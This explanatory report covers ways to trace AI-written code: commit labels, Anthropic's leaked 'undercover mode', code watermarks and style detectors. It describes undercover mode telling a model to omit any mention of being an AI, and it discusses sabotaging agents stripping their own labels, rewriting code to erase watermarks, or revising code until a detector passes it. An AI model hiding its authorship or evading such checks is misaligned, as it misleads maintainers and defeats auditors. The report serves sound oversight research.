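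The update didn't correct existing commits, as someone pointed out in the FreeBSD forum thread *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*. Deleting a trailer changes the hash of that commit and of every commit built on it, and most projects avoid changing history that other people have already copied. An auditor could give less weight to Copilot trailers from those weeks, but Git doesn't record which editor made a commit, and anyone slow to update could have gone on adding false labels.

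Hand checks like those in the census would probably miss these errors, because a person reading the commit message would see a normal Copilot trailer and count it as correct. The precision figures therefore measure how often search results are real agent labels, which is an easier test than whether the labels are true.

### Settings that remove labels

Removing labels is easy. Developers in a Hacker News discussion, including d4rkp4ttern, say that Claude Code and Copilot's command-line tool both have a setting for it. One contributor found that telling the model to leave out the label didn't always work, and now uses a script to delete any that remain. Another, who works on a product that runs Claude Code internally, replaces Anthropic's label with the product's own. Those commits still have an attribution, but a search for Claude's name would miss them.

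### Undercover mode

Anthropic also built a feature called undercover mode to leave labels off its own staff's work. The feature was in a file the company accidentally published on 30 March 2026, which exposed some of Claude Code's source code, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

*source dump of claude code* reproduces the relevant file. The mode works only in the version of Claude Code that Anthropic's staff use. It is on by default and turns off only when the software confirms that it is in a listed internal repository. Staff can force it on but not off.

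When the mode is on, Claude Code removes all attribution and gives the model extra instructions for writing commit messages and pull requests. The model must not reveal codenames, unreleased version numbers, internal projects or Slack channels. It must also leave out co-author lines and "any mention that you are an AI", and write its messages "as a human developer would".

Some developers read this as a way to protect company secrets. The comments in the file support this reading, since they describe the mode as a way to avoid leaking codenames and other internal information. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion added that ordinary users have no such codenames to leak and can already turn attribution off. Others thought the mode was meant to pass off AI work as human in public projects, citing the ban on mentioning AI.

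The instructions were probably meant to protect secrets rather than to hide AI authorship, but the maintainers of a public project would still receive a commit that looked as if a person had written it. The instructions go further than secrecy requires, since a plain "AI-assisted" line would reveal no codename. They even give "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6" as an example of what not to write, although the unreleased versions they list are later ones. Anthropic may have preferred a blanket ban because it is simpler than trusting a model to decide which details are secret.

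Anthropic does not appear to have explained undercover mode publicly. In its statement in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error" and addressed customer data, but not the mode. DeepLearning.AI suggests that the mode may let Anthropic test unannounced models, or work with unannounced partners, without revealing them. The source code doesn't show how often staff used the mode, or on how many public commits.

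### Should developers keep the labels?

The leak started an argument about whether removing labels is wrong. Comments in the Hacker News discussion show why people with nothing to hide might still turn attribution off, though they are not a survey of developers.

One objection to AI labels is about responsibility. A developer who objected to listing Claude as a co-author wrote that Git history should track accountability and ownership, "not your Bill of Tools", and asked whether a linter (a program that checks code for common errors) should get credit too. Others agreed that the person who submits bad code should answer for it, however they wrote it. But a project can label AI code and still hold the submitter responsible, as the Linux kernel's rule did by asking for an AI trailer and making the human submitter fully responsible.

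Another complaint is that the trailers are advertising. One contributor compared Claude's trailer to "Sent from my iPhone" at the end of an email, and another would have preferred a plain warning that the code was AI-generated. Brauner later also called the Linux kernel's trailer advertising.

Stigma is harder to deal with. One developer said that people remove the label because some maintainers are "hysterical" about AI. Another wanted to see Claude in a project's list of contributors to decide whether the project deserved any attention. Contributors have a reason to delete a label that can get good work dismissed unread. Using labels to catch sabotage could make this worse, because contributors who disclose that they used an agent would face closer review, with longer waits and more questions.

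Some developers decide case by case whether to credit an AI. One credits Claude in projects that Claude maintains almost alone, but not for a quick fix when the developer found the bug and checked the solution. Auditors therefore can't treat unlabelled AI code as a random sample of AI code, and small fixes may be especially likely to lack a label.

The main argument for keeping labels is honesty. One contributor called leaving them out a deliberate "lie of omission", since many people object to AI-written code and would want to know. A reviewer gave a practical reason, writing that AI-written code needs a different kind of review because AI makes different kinds of mistakes from people. When someone suggested that the label would become redundant once everyone used AI, another developer answered that it also shows which model wrote the code. That is the strongest reason to keep the label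 for tracing flaws, because knowing the model remains useful even if AI writes every commit.

### What a missing label is worth

A missing label is stronger evidence that a person wrote a change when more AI-written changes get labels. If human-written changes are rarely labelled as AI-written, the odds that an AI wrote an unlabelled change are roughly the original odds multiplied by the share of AI-written changes that go unlabelled. For example, if AI writes half of a project's changes, the original odds are 1 to 1. If 80% of the AI-written changes have labels, a missing label lowers the odds to 0.2 to 1, or a probability of about 17%. If only 10% have labels, the probability falls from 50% to about 47%.

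Public projects are probably closer to the second case, although nobody knows how close. About 10% of the commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 had the AI trailer. If AI had helped with 40% of all the commits, a figure invented for this example, a third of the unlabelled ones would involve AI. The census can't be used to find the real share because it counts only commits that left a trace of AI use.

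A company can do better by locking the attribution settings, keeping the harness's own logs and comparing them with the commits to count the missing labels. If the logs cover every agent and almost no labels are missing, the lack of a label on a change is good evidence that a human wrote it, at least while the agents are not trying to hide their work.

That evidence disappears if an agent can remove its own label. Undercover mode needed no more than a page of instructions, mostly telling the model to write an ordinary commit message without a trailer. An agent hiding sabotage could leave out its label the same way unless something outside its control added it. Where agents can write their own commit messages, reviewers should treat an unlabelled change as having an unknown author.

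## Can a watermark be put into code, and does it last?

Unlike a commit trailer, a watermark is part of the code, so it would survive a squash or a rebase, and turning off attribution in the agent's settings would not remove it. But code is hard to watermark because it has to run. The mark can use only choices that can be made without breaking the program, and a few lines must contain enough of those choices for a tester to detect the pattern.

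### The green-list method

Most of the watermarks that researchers build into a model's writing descend from one that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed for ordinary text in 2023. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, set out how it works. For each new token, four things happen:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next.
2. The watermarking software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but the same key and the same previous token always produce the same split.
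3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token. Red tokens remain possible.
4. The model draws the next token using the adjusted scores.

A tester with the key breaks the finished code into the same tokens, rebuilds the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Code written without the key should land on the green list about as often as chance predicts. The standard measure of the excess is

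z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens tested and g is the green share of the vocabulary. The product gT is the number of green tokens to expect by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation of that number. So z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance, and the tester reports a watermark if z passes a chosen threshold.

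Suppose half the vocabulary is green, so g = 0.5, and the tester finds 130 green tokens out of 200. The number expected by chance is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.07, so z is 4.24. Human-written code would score that high about once in 90,000 snippets.

Suppose a short function has only 40 usable tokens, 28 of them green. That is a higher green share than before, 70% instead of 65%, but z is only 2.53. A human-written snippet of this length has about a 0.57% chance of scoring that high, so a company that tested 100,000 of them at that threshold would get about 570 false alarms. This estimate is too low because the formula relies on the normal curve, which is inexact for so few tokens. Treating each token as a coin toss and calculating the probability exactly gives 0.83%, or about 830 false alarms.

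Many commits are shorter still. A fix of five or six lines might contain 30 usable tokens, and 26 of them would have to be green for z to reach 4. Testing the whole file doesn't solve this if someone else wrote most of it. Adding 800 unmarked tokens, half of them green by chance, to the 200 in the first example gives 530 green tokens out of 1,000, which lowers z from 4.24 to 1.90 even though the mark is still there. The tester therefore needs to know roughly which lines to test, and the commit history is the obvious place to look.

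### Why code leaves so little room

A green list can only influence the model's output where several tokens are plausible. This is usually measured by entropy, which is close to zero when one token is almost certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. An English sentence can often continue in several ways, but in Python, nearly every programmer follows `import numpy as`, which loads a popular mathematics library, with `np`. Gu and colleagues report an entropy of 0.048 at that point.

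A bonus of 2, within the range that researchers use, multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If the model is equally likely to name a variable `total`, which is green, or `result`, which is red, the bonus raises the chance of `total` from 50% to 88%. But if the model is choosing the name for a library it loads, and the red token `np` has a 99% probability, the bonus raises the chance of a green token only from 1% to about 7%. The model still writes `np` about 93% of the time, which weakens the evidence of a watermark. Writing a green token does more harm, because the program then loads the library under an unexpected name, and any later line that refers to `np` will crash.

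If `np` is green, it can cause false alarms instead, because it is then green after `as` in everybody's code, including code that people wrote by hand. Gu and colleagues warn that predictable tokens can inflate the green count in this way. The formula for z treats each token as a separate coin toss, but 20 repeats of the same phrase in a file amount to only one toss.

Forcing the wrong token can do more damage in code than in prose. A missing bracket stops a program from running, so the error is easy to notice, but replacing `+` with `-` may change the result without any warning. A careless watermark would therefore add accidental bugs that people looking for sabotage would have to sort through.

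### Marking only the safe tokens

The first remedy was to leave predictable tokens unmarked. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced SWEET, which uses the green list only where entropy is above a threshold. Detection counts only those tokens.

Finished code doesn't show how uncertain the model was at each step, so the tester has to run the original model over the code again. This is slow, and it means that an outside tester needs a copy of the model. Gu and colleagues tried smaller stand-ins. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems, SWEET's test detected 72.2% of marked programs with a stand-in of three billion parameters and 61.5% with one of a billion, at a false alarm rate below 5%. They then trained a network with 130 million parameters only to predict whether the next token's entropy would be high or low. Using this network for both marking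 and testing gave a detection rate of 78.7%, compared with 78.9% for SWEET with the full model.

In *CODE ACROSTIC*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) use counts from a large collection of existing text, instead of running the model, to find in advance which tokens tend to be followed by an unpredictable token. The tokens they find form a secret list of cues, and the software marks only the tokens that follow a cue.

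But a token with high entropy isn't necessarily safe to change. In *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, Kim, Park and Han (2025) sorted the tokens of Python programs by type and found that keywords such as `if` and `return` had the highest average entropy. On one benchmark it was 2.81, against 1.98 for names and other ordinary tokens. A model may well give `if` and `return` similar probabilities, but the choice between them decides what the program does. Even with SWEET's best settings, 12.6% of the tokens it selected on one benchmark were part of the syntax.

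Their own method, STONE, does not mark syntax. The model first draws a candidate token. If the candidate is a keyword, an operator, a bracket or other punctuation, a built-in type or a space, the software leaves the scores unchanged. Otherwise it adds the green bonus, and the model draws again. The watermark is therefore mainly in variable names, comments and text. Across four benchmarks in Python, C++ and Java, STONE scored 7.57% higher than SWEET for working code, on average.

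### Marking finished code, or training the model

Other methods change the code after the model has written it normally. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) does this with fixed rules. A variable can follow any of four naming styles, such as `num_val` or `NumVal`, and the choice of style carries two bits. There are also eight pairs of equivalent forms, and each use of either form in a pair carries one bit. For example, `x = x + 1` stands for 0 and `x += 1` for 1. The key determines which bit of the message each place in the code carries. In a long enough file, every bit appears several times, so the tester can take a majority vote, and an error-correcting code repairs some of the bits that the vote gets wrong.

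*SynMark* (2026) aims to let investigators both detect a watermark and find out which model wrote the code. It embeds a 24-bit message while the model is writing, which is enough for a four-character name such as "gpt4". The green-list methods described above only indicate whether the mark is present.

Choi and colleagues describe their changes as harmless to the program, but the test they report is that Python could still parse all 1,750 marked files. Parsing checks only a file's grammar, so it can miss changes in what the code does. For example, one of their rules changes `a + b` to `b + a`, which can give a different result when `+` is joining pieces of text. Their worked example renames a function's parameter, which would break any other code that refers to the parameter by name. It also turns `num_val <= 1` into `1 >= NumVal`, which does the same thing but might well annoy a reviewer.

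The third approach is to train the model to produce marked code. In *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes several solutions to each task. It gets one reward when a solution passes its tests and another when a detector identifies the code as the model's own. The researchers also retrain the detector periodically, so the model and the detector adapt to each other. No one specifies what the mark looks like. The drawback is that this method, unlike a green list, has no formula for the false alarm rate. Someone has to measure the rate on human-written code, and the result may not hold for other kinds of code.

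*RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the second and third approaches. A neural network chooses how to alter finished code, and it trains against a language model that keeps searching for better ways to erase the watermark.

### How often testers find the mark, and what it costs

Researchers often report detection as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen marked program scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows results on HumanEval from three studies, before anyone edits the code. "Working code" is the share of solutions that pass their tests on the first attempt, first without the watermark and then with it.

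| Study | Watermark | Working code | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Plain green list | 33.4% → 25.3% | 0.904 |
| Gu and colleagues | SWEET | 33.4% → 30.1% | 0.944 |
| Lin and colleagues | Plain green list | 53.1% → 54.3% | 0.685 |
| Lin and colleagues | SWEET | 53.1% → 54.9% | 0.692 |
| Lin and colleagues | Code Acrostic | 53.1% → 51.2% | 0.772 |
| Javidnia and colleagues | Plain green list | 55.2% → 30.8% | 0.771 |
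| Javidnia and colleagues | SWEET | 55.2% → 42.0% | 0.798 |
| Javidnia and colleagues | SWaRL | 55.2% → 58.2% | 0.725 |

SWEET lowered the share of working code by 13 percentage points in one study and 3 in another, while in a third the marked code did slightly better than the unmarked. The studies used different models and settings, so none of these figures can be taken as SWEET's effect in general. Much depends on how strongly the software favours green tokens. When Lin and colleagues made their own mark much stronger, the detection rate reached 59%, but the share of working solutions fell to 38%.

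In an extreme case, Kim and colleagues reproduced an earlier method called CodeIP and found its output easy to trace, with an AUROC above 0.94 on all four of their benchmarks. But between 0% and 9% of its solutions worked, so nobody would use a coding model like that.

SWaRL's gain in working code probably comes from rewarding the model for passing tests during training, rather than from the watermark. The unmarked model in the comparison had no such training. A fairer comparison would train both models to pass tests and only one to watermark its code.

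The methods that alter finished code break fewer programs. In RoCoMark's tests, over 99.7% of the programs that worked before marking still worked afterwards.

A test can also have a good AUROC but a low detection rate at the thresholds people would use. Choi and colleagues retested STONE on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, after correcting three errors in its published software. One error had kept the green list the same throughout instead of drawing a new one after each token. With the corrections and a bonus of 2, the AUROC was 0.869, but the test found only 42.8% of the marked programs at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 60.4% at 5%. At the weaker setting supplied with the software, the AUROC was about 0.64, below the 0.777 that Kim and colleagues had reported. Choi and colleagues have a rival method to promote, and they used a smaller model from the same family. Still,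 their corrections are specific enough to check, and the formula for z also predicts a low detection rate for such short programs.

Choi and colleagues report detecting their own mark in all 1,750 files tested, with no false alarms in the same files without the mark. In theory, unmarked code would match a given 24-bit message about once in 17 million tries. The experiment can't confirm a rate that low, since no false alarms in 1,750 files is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. The results do suggest the method works well on files of a reasonable size. The group with the shortest files averaged about 41 lines, and Choi and colleagues note that their short example function has too few places to hold the message. A small bug fix would have the same problem.

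Shorter messages need less room but cause more false alarms. RoCoMark's messages are four bits long. That allows only 16 possible values, so unmarked code would match a given message by chance 6.25% of the time. Training reduced that rate to 4.6% in one test.

### What survives ordinary editing

Code can change after an agent writes it even when nobody is trying to hide anything, as formatters rearrange it, colleagues rename things, and other agents rewrite it. *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) found that realistic changes to Python programs could easily prevent a watermark from being detected.

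Formatting does the least harm to watermarks that depend on a program's structure. Choi and colleagues' test uses the syntax tree, a representation of the program that leaves out spacing, blank lines and comments, so changing those has no effect. Green-list watermarks are more easily damaged because the green list for each token depends on the token before it. A formatter that changes a space or a line break can therefore change the list for the next token.

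Lin and colleagues measured detection on the code alone, without the natural language around it. Their own method's detection rate fell from 85% to 35%, SWEET's from 87% to 16%, and that of EWD, a similar method that gives more weight to high-entropy tokens, from 87% to 21%. They call this a comment removal attack, but in their printed example they remove a paragraph in which the model explains its solution. An agent's explanation would usually stay in the conversation and never reach the repository, so the lower figures are the better starting point for auditing commits, even if nobody has removed anything. Lin and colleagues used a single threshold for z throughout and don't state its false alarm rate.

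Renaming variables has very different effects on different marks:

- STONE's detection rate at 1% false alarms slipped from 42.8% to 39.5% after eight renamings, in the retest by Choi and colleagues.
- The mark that Choi and colleagues designed survived eight renamings in 97.6% of medium-sized files, where it had strong error correction. In the smallest files, which had room for less correction, it survived in 1.6%.
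- RoCoMark's AUROC was still about 0.90 after Zhang and colleagues renamed half the variables.

Some older marks were far more fragile. Choi and colleagues tested one called ACW. In their smallest group, it detected every marked file when the code was unchanged, but none after any single kind of change to names or structure.

### Rewriting by another model

Rewriting by a language model is the hardest change for a watermark to survive, because the model can replace the names, expressions and structure all at once without changing what the program does. Such rewriting is also becoming routine, now that a developer can ask one agent to tidy up another's work.

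| Watermark | Rewritten by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| STONE | GPT-4o | AUROC 0.777 | AUROC 0.600 |
| SWEET | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | AUROC 0.798 | AUROC 0.707 |
| SWaRL | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | AUROC 0.725 | AUROC 0.684 |
| RoCoMark | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | AUROC 0.974 | AUROC 0.741 |
| Choi and colleagues' mark | GPT-4.1 | 100% recovered | 0% recovered |

The rows come from different studies with different test programs, so they can't be used to rank the methods. SWaRL seems to lose very little, but Javidnia and colleagues used two small models for rewriting, with three and seven billion parameters. Results depend heavily on how capable the rewriting model is. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite their marked files, the message survived in 32.8% of them, because the model often left some names and structure unchanged. With four stronger models, survival ranged from 0% to 1.6%.

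Researchers designed RoCoMark to resist rewriting and tested it against newer models. Its AUROC averaged 0.742 across rewrites by five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When MiMo-V2.5-Pro did the rewriting, RoCoMark detected 46.4% of the marked programs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of unmarked ones. Two earlier methods, RoSeMary and SrcMarker, detected 40.6% and 36.2% after the same rewrites. So the best recent result still misses more than half of the rewritten programs. More training against rewrites doesn't seem to be closing the gap quickly, since the first two rounds raised the AUROC by less than 0.01 and a third brought no further gain.

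Choi and colleagues also prove that if a rewrite depends only on what a program does, a watermark made up of choices among names and equivalent forms of code can survive only by chance.

Real rewriting models don't quite meet that condition, because they read the old code and carry some of it over. In one of RoCoMark's examples, the watermarking network had turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash renamed all the variables but kept the `while` loop, and the tester recovered the whole message. The other two watermarks in that comparison had left the `for` loop unchanged, and neither survived intact. RoCoMark's survival therefore depends on how much of the old code rewriting models keep, which could change as models improve or users ask for more thorough rewrites.

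### Does any coding model ship with a watermark?

There is no public evidence that any major coding model watermarks the source code it writes. Choi and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no watermark in use could reliably trace code to the model that produced it.

OpenAI has come closest. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), a survey of AI companies' practices, listed a text watermark that OpenAI had researched but not released. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain, according to a guide from the editing service Vappingo. OpenAI began introducing it in stages in the European Union, for eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Like a green list, textGrain puts a statistical signal into the model's choice of words.

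It is unclear whether "text" here includes source code. Codex also writes explanations and summaries in ordinary English, where there is much more room for a mark. If textGrain covers only those, it might help identify a long pull request description as AI-written, but it couldn't be used to test the code itself. The restriction to the EU suggests the company is responding to Article 50 of the AI Act, which may not extend to code.

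Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May 2024 that its SynthID watermark would cover text in the Gemini app and on the web. The announcement doesn't mention coding tools. Outsiders would have trouble checking text for the mark because Google's public checking service, according to Vappingo, accepts images, video and audio but not pasted text.

### Who would hold the key?

In nearly all of these schemes, the company that runs the model would hold the key and have good reasons to keep it secret. Anyone with the key to a green list could check whether code still carried the mark, and could also put the mark into code the model never wrote. Even a public website that only showed whether code was marked would let people see when their edits had removed the mark. Choi and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem for every watermark of this kind and suggest limiting how often anyone can run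 such a check.

They propose a central detection service. An employer or a court would submit a piece of code, and the service would test it against the key of each registered company, at about 40 milliseconds per key. Green-list marks would take more work, because the tester needs the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) of each model family that might have written the code.

A customer who suspected a company's model of sabotage would then depend on that company, or on a service it cooperates with, to say whether the model wrote the code. Customers can read Git AI's logs themselves, but they can't check for a watermark without the key. Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this problem by letting a company prove a statement about a secret without revealing it. RoSeMary uses one so that an outsider can confirm the result of a watermark check without seeing the watermark.

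### Models that anyone can download

None of this applies to a model with downloadable weights unless the person running it cooperates. A green list is part of the software that draws tokens from the model's scores, and people who run a model on their own computers choose that software. A step that alters finished code is even easier to leave out. A mark like SWaRL's is in the weights, so a developer could release a model that already carried it. But users could then train the model further, which might weaken the mark. Javidnia and colleagues claim no protection in that case, as they assume that the owner hosts the model and that users see only the finished code.

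Downloadable models also weaken the watermarks of other models. Two of the models that reduced the survival of Choi and colleagues' watermark to 1.6% or less were downloadable Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters each. Even if every company that sells access to a coding model agreed to watermark its code, people could still rewrite that code with a downloadable model that adds no watermark.

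Watermarking is more likely to work inside a company that hosts its own models and lets its agents use no others. An AI laboratory could be in that position with the code that trains its next model. It would hold the key and wouldn't need to share it. If one agent rewrote another's code, the new version would carry a fresh green-list mark, because both agents would write under the same key. An agent that changed the code by running a script could still disturb the pattern, and a fix of a few lines would still contain too few tokens for a reliable test. The laboratory could partly make up for the short fixes by testing many changes from the same agent together, since z grows with the number of tokens, but it would still need its records to know which changes came from the same agent.

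## Can a detector tell machine-written code from the code alone?

A detector needs no label, log or secret key, so an investigator could run it on code whose author kept no records or deleted them.

Programmers have habits in how they name variables, lay out lines and structure loops. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam et al., 2015) used those habits to match programs to the people who wrote them. Its classifier picked the right person 98% of the time from 250 candidates and 94% of the time from 1,600. But the programs were contest entries, and the classifier had seen other work by every candidate. An AI detector's "human" class, by contrast, has to cover every programmer's habits, and a coding model can change its style whenever a user asks.

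### Measuring how predictable the code is

A language model tends to write the tokens that a language model would expect, and people stray from them more often. Fast-DetectGPT, a 2024 method designed for ordinary text, turns this into a number. A scoring model reads the finished code and gives a probability to every token that could have stood at each position. The detector then computes

score = (L − μ) / σ

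where L is the log-probability of the tokens actually in the code, added up over the passage. μ is the total to expect if the scoring model had drawn each token at random from its own probabilities, and σ is the standard deviation of that total. A high score suggests that an AI wrote the code.

Suppose the next token is a variable name, and the scoring model gives `total` a 50% chance, `result` 40% and `t` 10%. The average log-probability is −0.94. Writing `total`, at −0.69, raises L − μ by 0.25, while writing `t`, at −2.30, lowers it by 1.36. At predictable positions where a watermark can have little effect, such as `np` after `import numpy as`, a token with a 99% chance adds less than 0.05 whether a person or a model wrote it.

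The signal can also weaken because the investigator rarely knows which model to use for scoring. Output is easier to detect when the model is set to always pick the most likely token. Boilerplate that thousands of people have copied looks predictable even when a person typed it.

*Droid* (Orel, Paul et al., 2025) compared five ready-made detectors on a large collection of code. Fast-DetectGPT did best, with a weighted F1 of 67.85 out of 100, averaged over three kinds of software. It recognised 84% of the human-written samples and wrongly flagged the other 16%, or about one in six.

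### Counting habits of style

Other detectors use features chosen by researchers, such as the share of lines that are comments, the length of variable names, or the depth of the syntax tree. An ordinary classifier then learns how to weigh them. One advantage is that people can see which features influence the result. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) examined a classifier that counted words and short phrases, and found that names like `answer`, `output`, `result` and `index` pointed to an AI, while `li`, `nums`, `pos` and `cur` pointed to a person.

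Those human names come from programming contests, which supplied the training data. Contestants write names like `li` because they are short of time and nobody will read the program again. A professional working on a payment system is more likely to write `result`, which makes the code look AI-written. Layout habits are even weaker evidence, because a formatter can erase them and a user can tell a model to write fewer comments.

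### Training a neural network on examples

The third approach uses a neural encoder, a network that turns a passage of code, often up to 512 tokens, into a list of numbers. Researchers fine-tune the encoder on labelled samples until those numbers separate human-written code from AI-written code. Because the encoder learns features from the samples instead of relying on a list chosen by researchers, it can pick up combinations of coding habits that no one would think to count.

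A detector can also learn any other difference between the human and AI samples it trains on. For AICD Bench, Orel's team used SHAP, which estimates how much each token contributed to a verdict. The encoders relied heavily on contest templates, such as `#include` and `class Solution`, and explanatory words like "summary" often pushed them towards wrongly labelling code as AI-written. A detector like this works when the code it checks resembles the code it trained on.

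### High scores on familiar code

Detectors can score very well when the test code comes from the same collection as the training code. *Droid* introduced a collection of 1.06 million samples in seven programming languages, with code from 43 models and from three domains: general software from GitHub, contest problems, and research or data-science code. After training on all three domains, the larger version of its detector, DroidDetect, reached a weighted F1 of 99.38 on general software, 98.39 on contest problems and 93.24 on research code, using test samples from the same collection.

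When trained only on general software, the smaller version scored 99.30 on that kind of code, but 76.46 on research code and 53.73 on contest problems. Scores fell less when the programming language was new. A detector trained only on Java averaged 90.28 across all the languages.

*CoDet-M4* (2025) supplied about 500,000 samples in three languages, from five models, and a detector. On the Droid samples, that detector averaged 54.49 and recognised only 38% of the human-written code. After Orel and colleagues retrained the same network on Droid's own data, it averaged 93.63, so the gain came from the training data.

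CodeMirage, another 2025 collection, has 210,000 samples in ten languages from ten models. Fine-tuned encoders scored above 80% F1 on it, even when the code came from a model they had not seen or a model had paraphrased it. The AICD Bench paper suggests that CodeMirage may therefore now be too easy to be useful, although an F1 in the eighties would still mean many errors in a busy repository.

### What happens on unfamiliar code

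AICD Bench (February 2026) tests how well detectors work on code that differs from their training data. It extends the Droid collection to about two million samples, nine languages and 77 models from 11 families. In its human-or-machine task, detectors train on 500,000 contest solutions in Python, Java and C++. The test set has a million samples and includes other languages, research code and general software. The table gives macro F1, averaged over the detectors.

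| Domain | Language | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.63 |
| Familiar | New | 0.42 |
| New | Familiar | 0.20 |
| New | New | 0.21 |

As in Droid, a new domain makes detection worse by far more than a new language does. The 0.63 is an average over very unequal detectors, with a standard deviation of 0.30, which is why it looks low beside DroidDetect's 99. The neural encoders identified AI-written code almost perfectly when both domain and language were familiar, while some of the simpler classifiers were useless throughout.

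Over the whole test, no trained detector beat random guessing, which scored 45.73 out of 100. The best of them, the word-counting classifier, scored 43.05, and the neural encoders scored between 25.51 and 34.13. Fast-DetectGPT, which had no task-specific training that could mislead it, scored 44.99.

A detector can do worse than a coin toss if it flags everything as AI-written. Labelling every sample as human scored 43.83 out of 100, which is possible only if about 22% of the test code was AI-written. Flagging every sample would therefore give a precision of 22% and a detection rate of 100%, so the F1 for the AI class would be 2 × 0.22 / 1.22, or 0.36. The F1 for the human class would be zero, and the average of the two would be 0.18, or 18 out of 100. Six of the classifiers, all the ones that used syntax-tree features, scored exactly 18.02, so they had evidently flagged everything or very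 nearly everything.

The trained detectors' mistakes were mostly in labeling human code as AI-written. They had learned what human code looks like in programming contests, and they misclassified other kinds of human code.

A general-purpose language model did better without any training for the task. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of signs to weigh, such as template-like comments, unused imports and half-finished experiments, and told it to reason before answering. It scored 62.31 on a 5% sample of the test, up from 57.15 with only a bare question, but that is still far too low to support an accusation. The same approach lowered the score of a smaller Google model, Gemma 3, from 58.45 to 54.94.

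### Human code that every detector got wrong

For AICD Bench, Orel's team also looked at the samples that all the detectors misclassified. Every one was human-written code flagged as AI-written. The team concluded that detectors identify AI-written code well but struggle with the variety of human code. The claim about human code is convincing, but the result doesn't show that detectors identify AI-written code well. If six detectors flag nearly everything, they will hardly ever all miss the same AI-written sample.

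One example is a two-line Python script that reads some numbers and pairs them up, in a compressed style that few people outside contests would use. Another is a short program that prints "yes" or "no" depending on a contest name and a rating. Neither contained enough code to judge by. A third is a longer solution that includes a standard piece of text-hashing code with explanatory comments. Models are trained on a great deal of such boilerplate and often reproduce it, so when a person pastes it in, their code resembles a model's.

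*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes two similar errors. The detector flagged a one-line human function, apparently because it was concise and had no comments, and passed a GPT-4 function as human because its chatty comments read like a tutorial. Other detectors treat heavy commenting as a sign of AI. The same habit can therefore make code look human to one detector and machine-written to another, depending on their training data, so a programmer whose code is flagged could not work out what to do differently.

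Chauhan and Nur's detector wrongly flagged 24% of human code overall. They warn that false alarms may disproportionately affect developers whose style differs from the training data. In a company, such a developer might be a new hire from another field, or the one person who maintains an old system in its original conventions.

### Mixed and disguised code

In real code changes, a model often finishes a function that a developer started, or rewrites what the developer wrote. *Droid* and *AICD Bench* both include such mixed code, as well as code that someone has deliberately made to look human-written.

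The researchers produced the disguised code in two ways. They told a model in various ways to write like a human. They also trained models of up to nine billion parameters to prefer human answers, using 157,000 pairs that each contained a person's and a model's answer to the same task, and then had the trained models write new code.

Ready-made detectors did badly on disguised code. GPTZero, a commercial service, caught 10% of the disguised samples in Droid, and Fast-DetectGPT caught 48%. The detector from *CoDet-M4* caught 63%, but only because it flagged so much code of every kind. DroidDetect, whose training data included disguised code, caught 92%, and its larger version also correctly identified 98% of human code.

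AICD Bench has a harder version of this task, in which detectors must sort code into four classes and half the test samples come from sources absent from the training data. The best detector used ModernBERT, a general-purpose encoder, and reached a macro F1 of 61.65. The table shows how it classified samples from each class.

| True origin | Called human | Called AI | Called mixed | Called disguised |
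|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.7% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| AI | 2.8% | 78.1% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Mixed | 2.2% | 58.1% | 39.1% | 0.6% |
| Disguised | 7.3% | 18.6% | 1.9% | 72.2% |

The detector labeled 58.1% of the mixed code as fully AI-written. Many of those samples were human programs that a Llama model had completely rewritten. A rewrite like that can leave very little of the original programmer's style, so the label is arguably fair.

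In the table, the detector does better than its F1 suggests if a reviewer only wants to know whether AI was involved in a change. It labeled only 2.2% of the mixed code and 7.3% of the disguised code as human-written. However, it also flagged AI involvement in 23.3% of the code that people had written alone.

The 7.3% may not hold for sabotage, because these disguises came from small models or from a simple instruction, and the detector had trained on code made in the same ways. An agent with access to the detector could keep rewriting its code until it passed, which could make it harder to catch.

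### Naming the model

Investigators tracing a flaw would like to know which model wrote it, but detectors mostly can't tell from the code alone. AICD Bench tested how well detectors could attribute code to human authors or to one of 11 model families. ModernBERT again did best, with a macro F1 of 32.84 out of 100. It identified 7.0% of DeepSeek's samples and 80.7% of OpenAI's, though OpenAI's came from only two closely related models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It often mistook Gemini's code for that of Gemma, which Google also makes, and it labeled 47.6% of the StarCoder family's code as human-written.

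In this task the same encoder recognised 99.6% of human code, compared with 76.7% in the four-class task. A false alarm rate therefore depends on the detector, its training data and the test used, and a buyer who sees a rate quoted for a product should ask about all three.

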